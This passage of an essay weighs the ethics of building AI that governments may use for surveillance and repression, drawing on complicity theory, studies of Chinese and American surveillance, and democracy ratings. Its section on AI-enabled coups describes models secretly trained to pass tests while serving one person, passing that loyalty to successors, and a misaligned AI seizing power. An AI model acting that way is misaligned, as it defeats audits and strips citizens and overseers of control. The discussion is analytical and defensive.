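A researcher can easily imagine that she would be more careful than her replacement, so she should be able to name something she would do that the replacement would not. Oskar Schindler, whom MacAskill uses as an example, ran factories for the Nazis less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the profits to save the lives of more than a thousand Jews. But Schindler was in charge of his factories, whereas a researcher who works slowly or insists on an extra test may see her manager give the task to the colleague who would have replaced her.

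Companies are rarely identical either. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would preserve most of the American lead, so its contribution to that lead is highly replaceable. The pressure it puts on those two companies to hurry may be less so. Suppose 90 percent of its contribution to the lead would have happened anyway, but only half of the danger it adds (*k* = 0.5). With the illustrative benefit of 3 points and harm of 5, the net value is 0.1 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.2. Anthropic could answer that its example makes its competitors more careful, for instance by giving outside evaluators lasting access. If that reduced the danger by more than the competition increased it, *k* would be negative, and the company would both add to the lead and reduce the danger.

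The European founder is easier to replace at the American firm, which can probably find another twenty engineers. The local firm might not be able to, so her choice could matter a good deal to Europe while changing almost nothing in the United States.

### Taking part in someone else's wrong

These sums don't account for who does the harm. Kutz's book *Complicity* examines how individuals can be accountable for harms that groups cause. One of his cases is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many airmen took part that hardly any of them changed the number of deaths, yet it would be strange to say that none of them bore any responsibility. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains his principle that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make. On this view, they are accountable even if *r* is 1.

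An engineer who adapts a model for an agency that detains people without trial is clearly taking part in the detentions. The American researcher is a harder case, because she trained the model for general use and intends to help build a product, not to detain anyone. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would require knowing participation for complicity instead of intentional participation. By that standard, she might be complicit once she has heard about the contract, but taxpayers might be too.

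The best reply to Kutz is that someone's accountability for a wrong does not settle whether they should have refused to take part. If one airman had stayed at home, about as many people would have died, and the people under the bombs had no reason to care who dropped them. Kutz's principle is more convincing about what people owe afterwards. Even if an airman personally made no difference, he ought to care about what happened, feel regret and look honestly at what he did, and perhaps he should help to repair it. But a person who can foresee owing this has a reason to look for other work.

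Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin make complicity a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They open with a question that a soldier in a war-torn country asked Lepora: should he use condoms when he rapes? She said yes, and then wondered whether that made her complicit. In a later article with Goodin, Lepora (2017) counts even contributions that are only potentially causal. The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula for how much blame a contributor deserves:

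blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and knew what they were contributing to. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has no responsibility, and therefore no blame. Someone who doesn't share the wrongdoer's purpose can still deserve blame under the first half of the formula.

How much someone contributes to a wrong depends partly on how essential their help was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether it can be reversed. The engineer who adapts the model for the agency contributes more than the researcher who trained it. The Chinese engineer's contribution is unusually hard to reverse, because his employer can't withdraw weights once they are published. Help that anyone could have given is less essential, so replaceability reduces blame on this account, whereas Kutz thinks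 it doesn't matter.

Lepora and Goodin conclude that complicity is sometimes the best choice in a bad situation, as it was for Schindler. A flat ban on working for some regimes would have kept him out of his factories, though critics may prefer one because they find this conclusion too lenient. The formula also measures blame but doesn't set how much good would outweigh it. Lepora and Goodin mainly want people to notice that they have "a case to answer" before they are too deeply involved to leave easily. For the researcher, that would be when she learns of the contract, rather than when a newspaper reports what the agency did with her model.

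### Dirty hands and the lesser evil

If the researcher decides that taking the job is the best thing she can do, she may still feel that she has done something wrong, and Walzer, in *Political Action* (1973), would say that she could be right. He imagines a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel leader to find bombs hidden around a city. He argues that the order may be the right decision and still leave the politician guilty, which is known as the problem of dirty hands. According to Nick and de Wijze, Walzer was rejecting both absolute moral rules and simple cost-benefit reasoning. An absolutist would say that the politician must never order torture, and a utilitarian would say that he has nothing to feel guilty about if the benefits outweigh the harm.

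The best objection to Walzer is that he considers the politician both justified and guilty. If the politician had no better option, it is hard to see what he should have done differently, so perhaps his guilt is only a useful feeling that makes him slower to order torture next time. Walzer can answer that the prisoner was wronged, whatever the politician prevented, and that someone owes the prisoner something for it.

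The idea fits the researcher less well than the politician, because voters chose him to act for them and can remove him, while nobody chose her to decide that an American lead justifies sacrificing some immigrants' rights. Guilt can also make her feel better about carrying on, and it does nothing for the immigrants unless she acts on it.

Hannah Arendt was much more suspicious of such compromises. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (first published in a shorter version in 1964), she responds to German officials who said after the war that they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. She writes that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". The Nazis introduced their measures against Jews gradually, and officials accepted each one on the grounds that refusing would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. The competition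 argument could work the same way, because if the rival is bad enough, each new request from one's own government will look like the lesser evil.

Her own essay suggests the best reply. Arendt says that most of it applies to totalitarian states, which she distinguishes even from ordinary dictatorships, and elected governments are further still from totalitarianism. In less extreme conditions, people routinely choose lesser evils, such as when they vote for a candidate they dislike. Someone who always refused would leave every compromise to people with fewer scruples. Arendt also grants that staying in the government might have made political sense if the officials had tried to overthrow Hitler early on, but most of them were not conspirators. Her warning is therefore strongest against people who stay to prevent harm but can't point to any they prevented. The researcher could protect herself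 by writing down, before she starts, what she expects to prevent and what she would refuse to do.

Arendt also responds to the excuse that George's friend offered. Defendants in the postwar trials said they were only cogs, and that somebody else could and would have done the same. She thinks this can fairly describe how a bureaucracy works, but that a court can still ask why the defendant became a cog or remained one. She accepts that people who are truly powerless have a valid excuse for not taking responsibility for the world around them, which matters for the Chinese engineer, who cannot vote the Party out. But she does not think powerlessness excuses people who carry out the regime's work, because adults who obey a government are supporting it, and no ruler can do much without that support.

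The value of *r* depends on how many people refuse. An employer can easily replace the first qualified person who refuses, but each further refusal leaves fewer people to choose from. "Somebody else will do it" may be true for each of a hundred engineers deciding alone, but false if all of them refuse.

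## How powerful AI helps a government repress

Arendt thought that no ruler could do much without the support of the people who carry out orders. AI may make rulers less dependent on those people. It can already do some of the work of censors, informers and detectives, and it might later do the work of soldiers. The American researcher could contribute this year to what governments already do with AI, while other dangers depend on AI that nobody has built yet.

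### From a crowd to a list of names

Suppose ten thousand people join a banned march, and the government wants to find the organisers and prevent the next one.

The police can often collect far more messages than they have staff to read. Reading a million messages a day at ten seconds each would take about 350 full-time staff. A keyword search is faster, but it misses people who avoid the obvious words and flags others who use them innocently. A language model can classify messages by their meaning at little cost.

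People working for governments are already trying to use AI for repression. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. Their users had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media, and the tool's operators said it would pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, cites this case and tests how readily ChatGPT helps with such work. In spring 2026 it gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. Hussain chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, so the result doesn't show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some of the requests could also be ordinary technical jobs, such as building a face recognition system with several cameras, so a company can't simply block them all.

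The government can then link records that different organisations hold. Health insurers have people's addresses, and advertising companies have records of where their phones have been. Together, these records can show who was near the march and where they live. In *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*, David Karpa describes a Palantir app that the immigration agency ICE uses to decide where to carry out raids. The app draws on the records of 79 million people who gave their addresses to get medical care through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes.

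To identify people in a crowd, face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest match among stored photographs. Brookings' *How technology is altering citizen protests* notes that police can combine this with number plate readers, phone locations, social media and drones, and that some places have outlawed masks at protests. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes how protesters are adapting with forms of protest that expose them less. It leaves open whether these will work or surveillance will give states a lasting advantage.

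The last step is to arrest people before they protest. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The Russian system, Sfera, lets passengers on the Moscow metro pay with their faces. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before big public holidays, before any protest had begun.

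Arresting past protesters hardly takes sophisticated prediction, but predicting who will organise the next protest is much harder because organisers are rare. Suppose a city of ten million people has 1,000 organisers, and a system correctly flags 99 percent of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Its list would contain about 101,000 names, of which 990 would be organisers. The list would be almost worthless to a fair court, but a government willing to detain about a hundred innocent people for each organiser could use it as it is.

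### Keeping people quiet

Surveillance can make people censor themselves, even without arrests, if they expect to be watched. Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* reports an experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023. He reminded a randomly chosen group that the government could access their online activity, then asked everyone three sensitive questions, including whether it is justified to join protests for political change. The reminder raised the share of "prefer not to answer" responses to these questions by 3.3 percentage points, but made no difference for a harmless question about working hours.

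The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and close to zero among the rest, so those who knew most about what their government left out were the most likely to go quiet. Telling another group that encryption protected their answers did not make them more willing to speak. Everyone in the experiment already lived under surveillance, so it measured only the effect of being reminded of it. The full effect of living under surveillance could be much larger.

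A government can also use AI to try to change what people think. In the most worrying forecast, an AI talks to one person for years, learns what persuades them, and adapts its propaganda to them. The tools governments have now are cruder. Hussain cites a report that Venezuela may have used AI-generated newsreaders to spread disinformation. Fake newsreaders make propaganda cheaper to produce, but not necessarily more persuasive.

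### Whether it works: the evidence from China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao et al., 2023) provides the best evidence that AI reduces protest. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government purchases. One police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a face recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people.

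Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area about the size of a large city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

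It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduces unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder or rain, which affects whether a place has a protest when people are protesting elsewhere in China. They worked out which weather favoured unrest, then checked whether that weather had less effect where the police had already bought a lot of AI.

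An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by about half. AI that other local agencies had bought for uses such as hospitals and schools made no clear difference. This suggests that police use of AI, rather than a generally modern or competent local government, caused the reduction.

The quarter is a fairly uncertain estimate, and in the main analysis it only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. The police also didn't buy AI at random, so places that bought more may have become more repressive in ways the economists couldn't measure. The economists don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

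*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a larger study presented in August 2026, supports the main finding and makes it more precise. It used 8.2 million street photographs to map China's cameras and compared the map with 136,330 protests. Cities that had bought more face recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They reduced protests within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, but some of those protests may have moved a few streets away. The likely explanation is that a camera only discourages people from gathering in front of it, whereas police can use face recognition to decide whom to visit before a protest. This study also found only an association, so other differences between the cities could explain the result.

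Repression also helped the companies that supplied the tools for it. Beraja and colleagues found that a company that won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Many of these products were for commercial customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. So a Chinese engineer who works only on software for shops may owe his product partly to police money and data.

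### Xinjiang and the export trade

Most of the people in these studies could avoid the police by staying at home, but in Xinjiang the government watches people's ordinary lives. It mainly targets Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Sania and colleagues describe the region's police system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines biometric and medical data with people's locations, electricity use and digital communications. Officials can also record whether someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Some cameras that feed the system use software made to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance.

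Xinjiang's surveillance system has helped send people to detention and re-education camps. Its cameras use advanced AI, but according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, the system uses simple written rules to select people for detention. Such a rule might flag anyone who does a particular thing, with no estimate of whether they are dangerous. Xinjiang shows that a government can repress millions of people without frontier AI. Better models could still make the repression worse, because they could analyze far more of what the police already collect.

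China also sells surveillance technology abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals between 2008 and 2021, mostly by searching company announcements. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, while American exports showed no political bias once the economists adjusted for trade in other advanced technology.

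Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but not more of other advanced technology. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. The buyers' political institutions declined over the same period, but the purchases may not have caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down might both buy cameras and weaken the courts. The economists found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems.

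African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* cites a March 2026 study that found at least 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance for cities, much of it bought from Chinese companies or with Chinese loans.

These findings support Anthropic's point that Chinese surveillance technology harms people in other countries too. But the deals were for face recognition systems, and most came before the current race to build language models.

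### Taking power without soldiers

The systems described so far help police and officials do their jobs. If AI replaced those people, a ruler would no longer have to worry that they might refuse orders. In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

Amodei fears that what he calls powerful AI could help governments repress people. He defines it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. It can control machines but has no body, so it would replace clerks, analysts and censors more easily than riot police.

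No government has replaced its army or civil service in this way, but people can keep their jobs and no longer act as a check. Sania and colleagues examine Lavender, which the Israeli army has used to identify suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The army says analysts verify each one. According to investigative reports, some analysts spent only 20 seconds on a target, just to confirm that the person was a man, although about one in ten identifications was wrong. Analysts who approve targets that quickly are unlikely to refuse many.

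*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize a country.

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to that leader. The change might look like ordinary modernisation, since most armies would want AI that follows the chain of command. It becomes dangerous when the leader gives an illegal order.

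The loyalty could also be secret. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally in every test but serve that person when it matters. If the model then helped build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. Many agencies might be relying on these models by the time anyone noticed.

A small group might also have much better AI than everyone else. A few executives or officials could use it to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons, while courts, journalists and the opposition had only older models. This becomes more likely the better a country keeps its best AI secret from its rivals, so acting on the competition argument can make the danger worse.

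*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) discusses coups by militaries, by private groups that build their own armed force, and by elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on them. The last is the most relevant to a democracy. An elected leader already controls much of the state lawfully, and many of the limits on that leader depend on people who can resign, leak documents or refuse to falsify a count. A constitution gives little protection if those people are replaced by AI systems that do whatever the leader says.

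### Doubts about coups and ways to prevent them

A good objection is that all this requires far more trust in AI than governments have today. Armies are slow to adopt new equipment, and soldiers, judges and voters would have years to notice that machines were replacing people. A sudden military coup is therefore unlikely in the near future. The objection is less reassuring about elected leaders, who could start without robots by using AI in the tax office or the immigration service.

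Another objection is that the plotters themselves would be taking a huge risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself. This might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups are not always careful, and the rest of the population would suffer whether the plotters or the AI took power.

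People outside the government will also have AI. A newspaper could use it to find the pattern in a leader's appointments, and an opposition party could use it to organise. That helps only if their models are nearly as good as the government's and the government can't cut off their access.

Davidson and his co-authors therefore want companies to train models to refuse to help with coups, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to write rules for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. This last measure seems the most practical, because a plotter would have to corrupt several companies' models instead of one.

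The other safeguards have problems. An auditor may miss a loyalty that the model hides during tests. Sharing the best systems with more people gives spies more chances to steal them. If a military AI refuses illegal orders, somebody has to decide in advance which orders are illegal. If the company decides, its executives gain power over the army, and the refusal offers little protection if the president decides. A court or legislature would be a better choice, as long as neither the company nor the president could change the rules alone.

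### Amodei's rule for democracies

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", but he still wants democracies to have powerful AI. In his January 2026 essay, he proposes the rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries" (quoted in *On the Adolescence of Technology*).

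Amodei considers domestic mass surveillance and domestic mass propaganda entirely illegitimate uses of AI. He finds fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions harder to judge, because a democracy might need both to defend itself. His main worry about these, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants new laws to protect civil liberties, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

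The rule is more useful than a general promise to use AI responsibly, because it prohibits specific things even if they would help a democracy win. But almost every government watches some of its people, and the rule sets no threshold for "mass" surveillance. ICE can search the health records of 79 million people to find a much smaller number. An official could call that a targeted search, while the people whose records are searched might reasonably call it mass surveillance. Comparing a democracy with its adversaries is also a weak test if the adversaries are terrible, since a government can become much worse and still be far less repressive than the one that runs Xinjiang.

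The protection also depends on where people live. Amodei would let democracies use surveillance and propaganda tools against autocracies abroad. The European founder is neither an American nor the subject of an autocracy, so it's unclear whether the rule allows an American agency to read her messages. If she joins the American firm, she might help build the tool the agency would use to read them.

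Governments have needed their people as workers, soldiers and officials, which has given the public some power over them. In his reply to the essay, Mowshowitz expects the foundations of democracy to fail by default if AI takes over that work. A government could then respect both of Amodei's red lines and still have much less reason to listen to its voters.

### Supplying one use without the other

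The rule helps a builder only if she can supply the permitted uses without enabling the forbidden ones. How far she can do this depends on what the government would have to change to turn a permitted use into a forbidden one, as the following examples illustrate.

| Product | Use in defence | Possible use at home | What the government would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile interception | shooting down incoming missiles | hardly any | almost the whole product |
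| Finding flaws in software | repairing power grids | breaking into journalists' phones | the target |
| Summarising intercepted messages | following a foreign army | reading citizens' emails | the data |
| Armed drone swarms | stopping an invasion | attacking a protest | the orders |

An engineer who works on missile interception can be fairly confident about what her work will do. It is harder to be confident about a model that summarises messages, because the same model on the same computers may serve both defence and repression, and only the person who chooses the data knows which. Frontier models are much more like the summariser, since a researcher can't improve a model's reading of foreign military reports without also improving its reading of everything else.

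Building a system for a harmless purpose doesn't do much to prevent its use for repression either. The system that gave Moscow's passengers a convenient way to pay their fares also helped the police find protesters. Sania and colleagues advise developers to assume that governments may repurpose what they build, and to put technical protections into the product instead of relying on users to follow instructions. To show why instructions aren't enough, they cite the American company Flock Safety, whose number plate cameras operate in more than 6,000 cities. Police officers have to record why they search the data, but many enter reasons so vague that an auditor can't tell whether the search was proper.

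Builders can still make some abuses harder. If a system deletes its records after a day, a later government can't use them to find out who attended last year's march, and a fare gate that takes cards can work without face recognition. These protections work best when they remove data or abilities altogether, because a new minister can quickly reverse a setting. Karpa and his colleague Michael Rochlitz call surveillance infrastructure a ratchet because it is much easier to build than to dismantle and may outlast the government that wanted it.

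A government can still abandon a biased system. Amsterdam developed SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud. During testing, the developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens, and the city abandoned it after a series of audits. That took a government willing to test its own system, publish the results and give the system up. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, SlimmeCheck is the only one that officials are known to have formally dismantled.

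Separation is hardest for the Chinese engineer, because his employer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. Even a company that keeps its weights can stop an abuse only if it can find out what the customer is doing. The researcher should therefore ask who will be able to see how an agency uses her model, and whether that person could switch it off.

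## Comparing one's own government with its rivals

The researcher may never find out how an agency uses her model, so she has to form a view of the government that the agency serves. In the earlier worked example, the value of her work depended on how likely her own state was to abuse a lead and how likely the rival was. Nobody can measure either chance, but four questions make the guess less dependent on her mood:

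1. What does the government already do with the tools it has, especially to people who can't vote?
2. Who has told it to stop lately, and did it obey?
3. When can its people next replace it?
4. Would those checks still work if the government had much better AI?

She should ask the same questions about the rival government. Swapping the two governments' names also helps. If an American would call it tyranny for Beijing to buy its citizens' phone location data, she can't treat the same practice by Washington as routine.

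### What the democracy scores show

Two organisations publish the best-known ratings. The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg asks thousands of experts about their countries and combines the answers into a Liberal Democracy Index from 0 to 1. The index covers free elections, free speech, the right to organise, and whether courts and the legislature restrain the government. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties.

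| Country | V-Dem score for 2025 | V-Dem rank out of 179 | Freedom House score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.85 | 2 | 99 |
| France | 0.80 | 9 | 89 |
| Germany | 0.78 | 15 | 95 |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 81 |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | 9 |

The American score was 0.75 a year earlier. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over fifty years. They found the worst damage in Congress's ability to restrain the president, where the score fell by a third in one year.

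Europe has declined too, though more slowly. According to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, Italy's score fell from 0.79 to 0.64 between 2015 and 2025, Britain's from 0.79 to 0.69 and Germany's from 0.85 to 0.78, while France's barely changed. Hungary scored 0.32 in 2025. The European founder therefore can't answer any of the four questions for Europe as a whole.

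Freedom House gives China a political rights score of −2 out of 40. Scores can fall below zero because Freedom House deducts points when a government deliberately changes a region's ethnic makeup to destroy a culture or tip the political balance.

The United States still scores far closer to Italy than to China. But its score fell by 0.18 in 2025, and three more years like that would close its 0.53 lead over China. This is not a forecast, but anyone who uses the gap to justify building powerful AI should check it every year.

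### Whether the experts are biased

The ratings rely on expert judgement because qualities such as judicial independence can't be counted. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked instead at countable outcomes, such as how well ruling parties do in elections. They found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade, and suggested that general pessimism might be leading experts to give countries lower ratings. They conceded that leaders might also be weakening democracy in subtler ways that only an expert would notice.

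Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested the gloom theory on 334 of V-Dem's own experts. They asked a random half about the state of democracy in the world before asking about the expert's own country, and the other half afterwards. If global gloom were contagious, the first half should have been harsher about home. Their average was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.35 for the others, a difference small enough to be chance. (Oddly, the question did make them gloomier about their country's restaurants.)

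This is only partly reassuring, because several of the researchers help to run V-Dem and only about a fifth of its experts took part. The experiment also didn't test the suspicion that matters most here, that American professors mark down a president they dislike.

Between 2024 and 2025 the V-Dem score for the United States fell by 24 percent, while the Freedom House score fell by less than 4 percent and the Economist Intelligence Unit's by less than 3 percent. In a commentary printed with the organization's report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators argue that the report overstates the global decline in democracy. Yet they call the American fall "the big story" of the year and trace it mostly to declining media freedom and Congress's failure to hold the president to account.

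The American decline also began before this president took office. Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports a loss of 12 points over two decades, under both parties. Freedom has declined more widely too, with more countries' scores falling than rising in each of the past 20 years, according to Democracy Without Borders (2026). The researcher can be confident that her country is much freer than China and less free than it was, but she can't conclude from any score that it's safe to supply a particular agency.

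### What American agencies already do

A national average can hide what a government does to a small group. The immigration agency ICE is worth examining for this reason, because many of the people it pursues can't vote.

In the earlier example, ICE used a Palantir app called ELITE to search health records and plan raids. The government never published the privacy assessment of the app that the law required, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). ICE also let new employees use the app before they had passed background checks.

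ICE's interests now extend well beyond immigrants. *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) describes records of ICE analysing voter data on a mass scale, investigating nonprofits, and planning to add other information to the voter data and move it into ELITE. ICE might have a lawful reason, since noncitizens may not vote in federal elections, but to find a few of them it has to search the records of many citizens. In Maine, a lawsuit involving people who observe ICE's operations produced court records about another use of its data. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) explains that information ICE stores about a person can reach the officers who screen travellers at the border.

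ICE also plans to give more than 1,200 local police departments a face recognition app, according to a document that the news site 404 Media obtained and Raw Story's *'Recipe for disaster'* (2026) reported on. The app would let officers scan anyone's face without a warrant or consent. This is only a plan, but it fits the pattern of an agency acquiring a tool to use on immigrants and then using it on everyone else.

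European police want such tools too. Police in the German state of Hesse use Palantir software to link their databases. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in February 2023 that the laws allowing such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom. Hesse then rewrote its law and kept the software.

### Courts and elections that still bind

American courts still rule against the government. In October 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked President Trump's order to make voters prove their citizenship. In December the Supreme Court refused to let him send the National Guard into Chicago, and in February 2026 it struck down many of his tariffs. He withdrew the troops and ended those tariffs, though he immediately imposed new ones under another law.

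Whether a government obeys a court matters as much as what the court rules. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of Nikolay Glukhin, a lone protester whom the Moscow police had tracked down with face recognition. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, and the cameras stayed in place.

A list of the American administration's court defeats also overstates how much the courts have restrained it. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) notes that the administration often persuaded the Supreme Court to let its measures continue until a final ruling. Someone ICE deports in the meantime gains little from winning a year later. In September 2026 an appeals court also sided with the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

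Elections are the strongest check on the American government. Freedom House gives the country full marks for its presidential and congressional elections and for the opposition's chance of winning power, but only two points out of four for whether elected representatives decide policy. V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so its 2025 score does not cover the vote that most worried many people. Nord and colleagues were concerned about federal demands for voter lists and the harassment of election officials. Republican legislatures also redrew district maps, hoping to gain about seven seats, and California's Democrats responded with a map meant to gain five.

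In November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects hearings and subpoenas on AI once the new majorities take control in January 2027. Trump keeps his veto and his control of the agencies until 2029. Still, the result is better evidence that Americans can replace their leaders than any expert's rating, and the Chinese engineer has no comparable evidence about China.

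The fourth question is harder. Congress controls agencies largely through their budgets, and most enforcement spending pays for staff. If AI lets an agency do the same work with a tenth of the staff, a hostile Congress loses some of that control. Elections depend less on Washington, because states and counties run them and thousands of local officials count the votes. The federal government would find it hard to automate such a scattered system, so the researcher has good reason to worry more about federal control of elections than about most other policies.

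### Where the law leaves gaps

She might hope that the law would stop the worst uses. In several important places it doesn't apply.

In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get records of someone's past movements from a phone company. But apps also collect location data, and brokers sell it. Federal agencies say they may buy this data without a warrant, like any other customer. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in April 2024, but the Senate never took it up. Montana restricted the practice in 2025, but a state law can't bind federal agencies such as ICE.

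The gap matters more now that language models can cheaply analyze all the data an agency buys. Amodei's proposed ban on bulk analysis would close it, but the ban won't protect anyone until legislators pass it.

The EU's AI Act is much stricter on paper. It bans indiscriminate scraping of the internet to build face recognition databases, and it restricts police use of live face recognition. But it exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. If police also use such a system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. The exemption's weakness is that the government decides, at least at first, which activities count as national security, and it can keep the evidence secret.

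The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, also excludes national defence and doesn't require states to apply it when they protect their national security interests. It does require those national security activities to respect international human rights law and democratic institutions, and European judges can enforce some of that through other laws. For example, the EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that a government that makes phone companies hand over data can't escape EU privacy law just by invoking national security. European citizens therefore have some protection, but a founder who sells to an intelligence service can't assume that the AI Act will limit how the service uses her product.

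The gap is wider still in China. A 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so the engineer's employer would have trouble refusing to help even if its managers wanted to.

### What human rights standards ask of a supplier

Legality is therefore a poor defence, and it isn't enough under the main international standard for companies, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles aren't binding law, but they apply to every company, whatever its size or country, and under them it should respect human rights even where national law requires less.

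How a company should respond to a government's abuses depends on its involvement. If an agency detains people without trial, a company that adapts a model to choose whom to detain is contributing to the abuse, so it should stop and help repair the harm. A company that sold the agency a general-purpose model may only be linked to the abuse through its product. It should then use whatever influence it has over the customer and try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do. It should make that decision sooner when the abuse is more severe.

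Under the principles, a company should also look for such risks before it signs a contract, consult the people who might be harmed, and keep checking afterwards. If immigrants' lawyers learn of a contract from a newspaper, the company is unlikely to have consulted many immigrants about it. The researcher can ask her employer whether it assessed the contract's risks, whom it consulted, and what findings would make it withdraw.

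According to the official commentary, good works do not offset a failure to respect human rights elsewhere in the business. By this standard, a company can't excuse its part in unlawful detentions by pointing to its work to keep America ahead of China. A consequentialist will find this too rigid, since a large enough benefit ought to outweigh a small enough harm. But the rule is useful in practice, because almost any company can convince itself that its other work does enough good to outweigh the harm, and the people detained have no way to check that claim.

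### Governments pass and capabilities stay

The AI industry's data centres and skilled workers will probably outlast the present government. That gives someone who distrusts the government a reason to build if decent successors will inherit the industry, but a reason not to if the successors will be worse. This argument for building also fails if AI helps the present government stay in power.

An illustration shows how much depends on that last possibility. Suppose a data centre will last ten years, two under the present government and eight under its successors. Each year of use by a good government is worth 1 point, each year of use by a bad one costs 1 point, and the present government is bad. If the successors have a 75 percent chance of being good, the data centre is worth

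−2 + 8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 2 points.

If there is also a 20 percent chance that AI keeps the present government in power for all ten years, the expected value of each later year falls from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the total becomes −2 + 8 × 0.2 = −0.4. With these numbers, a one-in-six chance of entrenchment would reduce the total to zero.

Past cases are somewhat encouraging. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed about 70 percent of episodes of democratic decline in the current global wave, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. Poland's decline began in 2015 and ended when voters removed the ruling party in 2023. But Poland's democracy score is still below its 2015 level, because the new government has had trouble undoing what the old one did to the country's institutions. And none of the governments that lost power had AI that could replace its officials.

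The argument can also count against people who like their present government. France elects a new president in April 2027, and Emmanuel Macron can't stand again. A French engineer who trusts him should ask what the least trustworthy candidate with a real chance of winning would do with the same AI system.

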